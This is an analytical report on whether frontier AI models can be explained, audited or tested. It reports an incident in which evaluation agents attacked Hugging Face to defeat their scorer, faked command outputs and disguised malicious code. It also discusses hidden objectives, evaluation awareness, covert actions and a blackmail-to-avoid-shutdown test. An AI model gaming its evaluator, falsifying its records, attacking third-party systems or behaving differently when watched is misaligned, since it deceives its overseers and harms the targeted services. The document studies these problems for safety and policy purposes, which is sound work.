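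The agents' earlier actions support this. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. Many had also concluded that their own tasks were impossible, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. But the agents thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

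Their chains of thought support the same conclusion. In a summary published under the report's title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials. The chains of thought were especially useful because the agents were trying to defeat a check they wrongly believed OpenAI had set up. An investigator who considered only what the agents stood to gain might never have guessed their motive.

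This is good evidence about the reason for the attack, but the investigators were cautious. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, which itself accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't clearly describe this as deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

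The numbers also depended on how the investigators defined a motive. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria came to about 50%. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked some of the recorded results of their own commands. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to find.

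The investigators also couldn't run the kind of experiment that worked for the photo of the oak, because about 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. With access to that model, they could have told new agents that the scorer didn't read transcripts, then checked whether the agents still joined an attack.

Even a definite answer about the attack would not have established the agents' objectives. An agent that pursues its own score would want to trick the scorer. But some agents ran experiments to get information for the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. This suggests they were trying to help the group, although some of them thought they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents' training had rewarded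 collaboration in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An agent that pursues scores, one that helps its group and one that obeys other agents might all have joined this attack, but they might behave differently from each other in a company's billing system.

Agents also responded in different ways. A comment on the LessWrong version of the report quotes a passage about an agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

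The agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions most relevant to objectives, such as whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances and how training produced their behaviour. METR thinks an inquiry should cover both questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to try to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

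Later investigations may have less evidence to work with. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but didn't seem interested in manipulating their chains of thought. The investigators don't know why, but they suggest that OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on chains of thought may have contributed. Greenblatt wrote that he had no strong reason to expect the AI analysts to sabotage this investigation, but he doubts that this will remain true, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

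### What a clean search is worth

A common argument for inspecting models' internals is that a deceptive system can tell people whatever they want to hear, but faking the computation behind its words would be much harder. This is a good reason to look inside, but failing to find a hidden objective doesn't show that there isn't one. Neel Nanda's warning that interpretability techniques can miss important things is especially relevant here, because a hidden objective might depend on a small part of a model. Someone who understood 99% of the model might still not know whether the remaining 1% contained it.

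The value of a clean result depends on how many hidden objectives the search would catch. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If it catches a share c of hidden objectives, the chance that the model has one after a clean result is

0.10 × (1 − c) / [ 0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 ]

| Share of hidden objectives that the search catches | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
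| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

The 75% figure matches Anthropic's game, in which three of four teams succeeded, and the 20% figure is slightly below the average for the hardest models in AuditBench. A clean result is fairly reassuring at 75%, but at 20% the auditor learns little from it.

False alarms would make a positive result less convincing. If 10% of models had a hidden objective, and the search flagged 75% of those models but also 20% of the models without one, a flagged model would have only a 29% chance of having a hidden objective.

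Nobody knows which row of the table applies to a frontier model. Researchers can measure how much a search catches only if they already know a model's hidden objective, so they plant one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. An objective that emerged gradually over all of training might be spread more widely. Developers also work far harder on what a commercial model says about itself than researchers do with their test models, which could make questioning less informative and inspection relatively more useful.

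One reply is that several imperfect searches can together provide strong evidence that a system has no hidden objective, and that safety doesn't require proof. Suppose the initial chance of a hidden objective is 10%. If two searches each catch 75% of hidden objectives and their failures are unrelated, two clean results reduce that chance to 0.7%. Five clean results from searches that each catch 20%, again with unrelated failures, reduce it to 3.5%.

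But failures are often related. One of AuditBench's models was hard to expose with any tool that used its internals, and on the hardest type of model, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat. If a second search misses the same objectives as the first, the chance stays at 2.7%. An auditor therefore gains more from methods that work differently, such as reading activations and sampling unusual text, than from repeating the most successful one.

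A more ambitious reply is to avoid the search altogether. If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could build a new model from the explained part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden there. Current methods are nowhere near good enough for this, since GPT-4's predictions became much worse when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder. The explained part might also be unsafe, because some explanations could be wrong and mechanisms that look harmless separately could cause harm together.

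The best argument for searching models for hidden objectives is that a search can be useful when it finds one, even if finding nothing proves little. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden objective, and a search detects two of those 10 with no false alarms. It would expose two dangerous models that might otherwise have been deployed, but it would pass the other eight along with the 90 that have no hidden objective.

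## The argument that advanced systems cannot be explained

The investigator missed most of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench's hardest models. Better tools might find them, but some researchers think no tool will explain the most capable systems, either because a true account would be too long for anyone to grasp or because there is no simple mechanism to describe. If they are right, a law requiring explanations of frontier models would mostly produce false ones.

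### Accurate or understandable

Yampolskiy (2019) makes the most sweeping claim in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, would be unexplainable even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He accepts that people can explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

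1. A large network's decision depends on its whole calculation, which may involve billions of weights.
2. An accurate explanation must keep all the information that contributed to the decision.
3. A person can grasp only a little information at once.
4. Some decisions can't be described more briefly without losing information.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a network that considers a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant, with an explanation that mentions only the two most important. He considers the explanation inaccurate because the other 98 facts also contributed, and the decision could have been different if the network had used only those two.

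The second premise is the weak one. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with more than 50 risk points. An applicant's debts and late payments give her 90 points, and the other 98 facts could lower her total by at most 30, so she would still have at least 60 points and be refused. A letter that named only her debts and late payments would give a complete reason for the refusal, even though it would leave out much of how the network reached her exact score. If the other facts could lower her total by 60 points, the bank would have to name some of them too. Finding the most that the other facts could lower her total is easy when a model adds up points and much harder in a large network, where the effect of one fact depends on the others.

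Yampolskiy accepts that, by his standard, people can't explain their decisions either, and points out that most can't say how they recognise a face. But nobody expects a loan officer to describe the activity of her neurons when she gives her reasons for refusing a loan, and the law has always required less of an explanation than the second premise does.

For the fourth premise, Yampolskiy borrows a counting argument from data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same holds for any length. This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that an AI will ever make a decision that corresponds to one. Trained networks also seem to contain a lot of redundancy. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) describes the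 "lottery ticket hypothesis" that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained separately. The smaller network might still be far too big for anyone to follow, so Yampolskiy could be right in practice even though the counting argument doesn't prove his premise.

Yampolskiy also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given consistent set of rules, and he infers that some decisions have no explanation. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) notes that this inference depends on equating explanation with proof. The two differ in the case of the refused loan. The network refused the woman after a finite calculation that anyone with the weights can repeat. She wants to know what in her file led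 to the result, and a proof that the bank was right would justify the refusal without giving her that reason.

### Following an explanation and checking it

Yampolskiy separately argues that, because our ability to understand is limited, a superintelligence would often have to either simplify its explanations or lie to us. A parent asked by a five-year-old where babies come from can likewise simplify, by saying that a seed and an egg join together, or lie, by saying that a stork brings them. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligence could design its lies to suit each listener.

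A simplified explanation can still be true, and it is useful if the listener can check it. Yampolskiy mentions a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies at each of 11 turns, the full explanation contains 177,147 lines of play. No one could read them all, but another chess program could try every one, and people can test that program on positions they already understand.

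| Claim | Can a person follow it? | Can a person with tools check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The queen sacrifice forces checkmate | Not in full | Yes, by trying every defence |
| The 300 deleted records were duplicates | Yes | Yes, by comparing a backup with the remaining accounts |
| These billions of operations produced the delete command | No | Yes, by rerunning the model with the same settings |
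| The agent works towards correct accounts | Yes | Not reliably with current methods |

The claim about the agent's objective is short and anyone can understand it. Length has little to do with why the agent is hard to explain, so even a much cleverer reader would need evidence that the claim was true.

### Complex systems and a poor record

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) makes a narrower argument, against mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections, and that scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from their smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracking molecules. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte.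 Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

This argument is persuasive if a single paragraph has to replace the model, but most explanations don't have to do that. "There was a monster in the way" correctly explains one of the CoinRun agent's jumps, even though nobody could play the game using only that sentence. A description of the whole model could also be long, provided people can look up the part they need, as they do with a country's laws or a map.

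Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument is that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to handle one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the failures of saliency maps and sparse autoencoders.

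The argument that advanced systems cannot be explained goes too far. Its proponents' list leaves out Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku from two months earlier, which included successfully swapping Texas for California in the model's internal representations. But that work gave satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts, so the evidence does support low expectations of a complete account.

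Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering rather than concluding that AI is unexplainable. This method looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses those patterns, and they report using it to make models more honest. If it works as they hope, a developer could explain some of a model's behaviour without knowing its circuits.

### When losing detail matters

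Sarkar argues that explanations have to stay roughly the same size while models grow, because people can take in only so much information. Explaining each new generation of models therefore requires more compression, which moves the explanation further from the calculation behind the output.

More compression doesn't always make a summary worse. The average energy of a gas with 10,000 molecules typically fluctuates by about 1%. With 10²⁰ molecules, the fluctuation is around a ten-billionth, so temperature describes the larger gas far better even though it leaves out much more detail. Sarkar himself gives a similar example: the Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids well although they ignore the particles. Medicine also relies on partial accounts. Neurologists use MRI scans without tracing individual neurons, and they learn where the scans are misleading.

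These comparisons help the case for explanation less than they seem to, because physicists and doctors know a good deal about when their summaries fail. Engineers know that the usual equations for fluids stop working in very thin gases, and can calculate roughly where. Developers can't do this for a summary of a language model, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are right to worry about edge cases. If a summary correctly predicts 99.9% of an agent's actions, and the agent takes 5,000 actions in a week, the summary would be wrong about five of them. That would hardly matter if the five were file searches, but they could be the only actions that week that deleted anything.

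Some writers think there is a limit in principle to how well advanced systems can be explained. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, argues that an advanced agent's interaction with its surroundings is plausibly computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict the result faster than by running the whole process. The post accepts that coarser models could still make robust but limited predictions about new situations. A company that wants to know whether its agent will ever delete a customer's only account doesn't need to predict every step, so it might be able to find out even if the interaction is irreducible.

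Sarkar, too, is less pessimistic than his title suggests. He thinks it may be impossible to explain every output of a very large model satisfactorily, but observes that people explain themselves well enough for most purposes. An employee who was late because her bus was cancelled doesn't need to explain what happened in her brain. He also thinks that most uses of AI will be too mundane to need explanations. That is less reassuring for general-purpose models because, as he says, the same model may do both trivial and risky work.

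### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Studies of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, provide some direct evidence on whether people can learn from a machine what no human knows. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network nonetheless represented many concepts that human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched for concepts that humans did not have.

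AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They searched for a direction v in the activations that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ  at every step t

while involving as few neurons as possible. Such a direction might represent something the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces.

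They then kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI agent without it improved at the relevant positions after seeing examples. To test whether concepts were new, the researchers used 17,184 positions to compare activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways, and the researchers kept only concepts that contained information specific to those games.

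In one example, AlphaZero, playing White, has an obvious attack on the black king. Instead, it moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, tried to solve positions like this before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in other examples. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess. Schut and colleagues report that all four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards, and call the result a small proof of concept. Because the study compared the same four players before and after, some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles.

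The result counts against the idea that whatever a superhuman system knows must be beyond people. It gives little indication of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filter discarded concepts that were hard to teach. The grandmasters also learned from examples. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to name the concepts without oversimplifying them, so even successful teaching didn't produce a written explanation of the kind a refused applicant could be given. An auditor looking for a hidden objective also lacks the reliable check that chess provides on whether a move was good.

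### Amodei's target for 2027

The most prominent optimist is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wrote that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, an "MRI for AI". But he thought AI systems as able as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, several years before the dependable diagnosis he was betting on.

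Amodei cited recent progress as evidence. Researchers had gone from studying individual neurons to finding millions of features and then tracing circuits, and several teams had succeeded in Anthropic's auditing game. He did not claim that a complete account was near. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the features covered perhaps 3%. Amodei also had a commercial interest in this work, since he hoped to sell it to industries that need explanations. Even so, he opposed making such inspections of models compulsory at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require.

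By late 2026, public evidence fell well short of the target. In AuditBench, for example, tools that read or changed activations helped little or not at all on the hardest models. Anthropic has also changed how it works towards the goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work and now favours research likely to help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the work has become more urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate real incidents, where people want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

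### Using AI to interpret AI

An inspector working eight hours a day and spending ten seconds on each feature would need more than 28 years to review 30 million features and about 950 years to review a billion. Developers therefore use AI systems to label the features, a method Amodei calls autointerpretability, and they hope to automate the search for circuits too.

A newer tool, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, turns activations into English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude refused and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions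 of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context".

A description can produce an accurate reconstruction and still be false. Two models trained together could come to use a phrase in a way that the second model decodes perfectly but a human reader misunderstands. Yampolskiy anticipated part of this problem when he argued that an explanation for another AI would be either inaccurate or tied to that system's way of encoding information.

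People can still test the results without redoing all the work. An inspector could draw 300 labels at random and check whether each one predicts which new texts activate its feature. If 270 pass, she can be fairly confident that between 86% and 94% of all the labels would, even if there are 30 million of them. This works for ordinary mistakes, but it would not protect her from a labelling system that falsified labels to hide something. If it had falsified just 30, her sample would have about a 0.03% chance of including one. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar worry about the model that read the transcripts for them. An inspector could have an unrelated system label the same features and then examine where the two disagree, though that assumes they wouldn't make the same errors or hide the same things.

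### Why DeepMind's team changed its goals

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out to reverse engineer models almost completely. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent the past year moving towards problems it could solve directly and measure. Wiblin, who had interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's view by saying the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

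In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains what changed his mind. In early 2024, his team worked on making sparse autoencoders score better at rebuilding activations, and he doesn't think he learned much from it. The team then asked what the autoencoders were good for, and found them useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better. One was the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to signal whether a concept is present.

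He was also impressed by what Anthropic did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in safety tests because it had recognised them as tests. The researchers took the model's activations on a prompt about being tested, h(test), and on one about talking to a real user, h(user), and used the difference to change its activations h during the evaluation:

h′ = h − [ h(test) − h(user) ]

The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, and nobody had to map a circuit to get this result. Nanda says the ambitious work was essentially no use for this, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued seven months earlier. They also recommend the kind of method that worked here.

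Nanda's team now begins with a goal that matters for safety, picks a task on current models that stands in for it, and checks whether a technique helps. Researchers can follow their curiosity for about two weeks before they have to look for such a task. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, calls this approach "quietly broken". The post describes the older research as a bet that real understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance, and a two-week deadline could end such research too early. A technique can also do well on a stand-in task and fail on the problem it stands for. Nanda accepts this risk because researchers easily fool themselves without an objective task.

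Nanda now concedes that there is no foreseeable way to understand a frontier model so completely that its developer could rule out deception. His reasons are about which methods have worked, not whether explanation is possible in principle. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of techniques, each adding some confidence that a system is safe. He also expects that if a model does something alarming, such as putting a security flaw in monitoring code, interpretability will help its developer find out whether the model was confused or meant to do it.

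## The argument that testing can replace explanation

A developer can test a frontier model even if nobody can fully explain it. Some writers think such testing is enough for safety, because systems that work protect people whether or not anyone can say why they work. These writers draw much of their argument from medicine.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still not certain why it helps. But convincing explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

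The philosopher Alex John London applied this history to AI in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes his conclusion that ranking explainability above accuracy is unwarranted where people know little about the underlying causes. A less accurate system misses more diseases, which harms patients. Doctors often can't explain their own judgements either, so London sees no reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

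On this view, accuracy always means accuracy at a particular task. The pneumonia model's low risk scores for patients with asthma accurately predicted who would die under the usual care, but nobody had tested whether the scores were a good guide to whom to send home. Someone still has to notice that these are different questions, and a readable rule about asthma makes the difference much easier to see than a table of error rates does.

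Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical models. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on software that supports clinical decisions, supports such caution on the grounds that explanations may make a system's wrong predictions harder to recognise and that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the explanation for a cause. These are good objections to the post-hoc methods now on sale, but they have less force against a short list of rules that predicts equally well.

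*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) proposes making validation a central part of AI regulation. It sorts systems by whether their outputs are reliable and whether anyone can explain them.

| | Explainable | Opaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validated | The best case, but often limited to simple models or low stakes | Acceptable with safeguards, such as audits and liability |
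| Not validated | Suitable for supervised trials, not for high stakes | The most dangerous case, which may need a ban |

Regulators would require tests before and after release, and developers might be strictly liable for failures. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel concede that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and they would still make developers invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable. Their scheme works only if someone can tell which category a system belongs in, and they leave open how far this is possible for systems that change.

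### Which decisions need a reason

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a duty to explain depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but accepts "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks requiring AI to be explicable in general is as odd as requiring it of children.

One of Robbins's examples is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. A general explanation requirement would prevent its use. Robbins says the system can't cause harm because an operator without it would have missed the same cases. But an operator who has learned to trust the system may stop listening for the cases it misses.

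Refusing a loan does need a reason, and Robbins is stricter about this than the Court of Justice, since he would not let machine learning make the decision at all. He argues that an explanation is useful only if a person can check that the grounds were acceptable, and that anyone who already knows the acceptable grounds can write them into an ordinary program. But a bank may know that debt is an acceptable ground and nationality is not, and still need data to learn how much debt is too much at a given income. A person can check rules learned from data if they are as simple as Rudin's short rule lists.

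Robbins' principle is hard to apply to the agent that moved the customer accounts. The agent uses the same command to delete a duplicate record, which needs no explanation, and to delete a customer's only account, which does. The company can't sort several thousand steps in advance into those that need an explanation and those that don't.

### What accuracy leaves out

Buijsman's main reply accepts that outcomes are what count, but distinguishes a system's accuracy from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he cites, people helped by an 86% accurate AI spotted deceptive hotel reviews 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without it. In another, recruiters did worse with a more accurate system, apparently because they put in less effort.

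A defender of validation can accept all of this and test the person and the system together. The experiments are weaker evidence that explanations help. Buijsman concedes that the common explanation methods have done little to help people rely on AI appropriately. He says that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions in practice, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

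His point about correcting mistakes is harder to answer. A test can show that a system fails without showing why. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess the cause from the shape and colour. The causes of most errors are less obvious, and a developer who doesn't know the cause can't be sure that a fix will cover the next case. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also reply that clinical validation alone can't prevent a loss of control.

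Other philosophers hold that people are owed reasons however accurate the system is. Buijsman cites Kate Vredenburgh, who thinks people need explanations to stand up for their interests, and Seth Lazar, who thinks power over people is illegitimate without them. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, answers that the plausible version of this claim is that people are owed reasons why their society permits a system. A regulator can supply those reasons by reviewing how safe and accurate the system is, even if no one knows how it reaches its outputs.

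This works better for a medical scanner than for the refused loan. The woman may agree that the bank was entitled to use its network and still think its decision about her was wrong. A national error rate gives her nothing to contest. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI automatically pays straightforward claims and passes the rest to an employee, who decides without the AI's help. Everyone who is refused can get reasons from a person, although the AI remains opaque. The bank could do the same by letting its network approve loans but never refuse them. The company with the agent couldn't, because people would have to redo most of the week's work.

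### Three million clean trials

Testing has a cost that rises steeply as failures get rarer. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each task. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the largest p that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. If each test were a week-long migration, 10,000 agents working in parallel would take almost six years to complete three million.

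A low bound on the failure rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a company that gave the agent 50,000 tasks a year might see 15 failures, and any of them could delete a customer's only account.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer makes 10,000 tests by changing names and dates in 20 scenarios, and failure depends only on the scenario, she has effectively run 20 tests, and the bound is about 14%.

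It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The CoinRun agent could have had an excellent bound on its training levels, but that bound would not have applied once the coin moved. The bank is in a better position, since next year's applicants will mostly resemble last year's and it can tolerate a few errors in a hundred. London's argument suits systems like the bank's, which do one job that people can specify and test. A frontier model has no fixed set of jobs to test, and its users keep finding new uses for it.

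### Looking for deception from outside

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) argues for testing from within AI safety. Segerie writes that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". If a developer announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he would expect ordinary prompting to have contributed more than inspecting the model's internals.

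Segerie argues that a list of features doesn't reveal which models are dangerous, because a feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that would use one or to a model that recognises one in a photo. In his view, danger depends on what a model can do and tends to do, such as hacking or flattering its users, and behaviour shows that more directly. A model might also form a plan to deceive only when an opportunity arises, so an inspector who looked earlier would find no such plan. He prefers adversarial prompts, consistency checks, deliberately built examples of deceptive models, and chain-of-thought monitoring.

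The AuditBench results mostly support him, since the most successful tool overall sampled unusual text and needed no access to activations. Later evidence is less supportive of his hopes for the chain of thought. He estimated about a 60% chance that models would reason in text people could monitor, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

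### When a model recognises the test

All of Segerie's alternatives involve watching what a model does or writes, so they are vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Aspirin works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Patients may also respond differently if they know who is getting the real drug, so researchers often conceal this from them.

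Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves when it does. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, running more of them provides no such evidence.

Researchers have evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' chains of thought sometimes mentioned being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The training may well have worked, but probably less well than the fall to 0.4% suggests.

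The problem has since made some tests hard to use. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in preliminary tests that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and many joined the attack to defeat the evaluation's scorer. A test can therefore make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in ordinary work.

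Developers can reduce the problem from outside the model by building tests from real tasks or by checking the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Checking the chain of thought fails when a model recognises a test without saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did this in the blackmail test, where only the descriptions of its activations showed any sign of recognition. Unstated recognition is more of a concern with Astra because its reasoning reveals less.

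In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that impressed Nanda, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested. Misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some of the safety tests, though the model still compared well with earlier Claude models. The original scores had therefore depended partly on that representation. Changing activations can disrupt a model in other ways, so such an experiment also needs a comparison with random changes of the same size.

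This is an exception to Segerie's rule, because more testing of the same kind would not have corrected the scores. It also requires far less of interpretability than a search for hidden objectives. The researchers needed to know whether the model represented the situation as a test and whether that representation affected its behaviour, and they can often find out both with current methods. They would still need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

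## What a requirement could bind in the most capable models

Developers can often find out whether a model recognised a safety test, but they may not check unless someone requires them to. The laws on frontier models mostly require developers to document their models, test them and report serious incidents.

### What frontier developers already have to do

| Rules | Status | What the developer must do | A model's internals |
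| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Document the model; for the largest models, also test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | The Commission can demand access |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary | Assess risks fully before release and bring in outside evaluators | Evaluators get access, with some exceptions |
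| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report critical incidents | No duty to explain them |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | No duty to explain them |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No duty to explain them |

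The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the agent. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation, including details of how they developed the model, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request. Under the Act, this documentation must cover what the developer designed the model to optimise for and, where applicable, the relevance of its parameters. The documentation rules require nothing closer to an explanation of how the model works. The CoinRun researchers could truthfully have written that they designed their agent to reach the coin, even though the agent would still have run past it.

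Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also evaluate a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties, though following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories must fully assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. They recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If researchers developed a reliable way to inspect models, the Commission could therefore start to expect its use without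 a new law.

The Code comes closest to requiring that someone look inside a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code's appendices, signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, chains of thought and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, but the evaluators don't have to explain how the model works. Signatories can do without outside evaluators if the model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if they can't find any after reasonable efforts.

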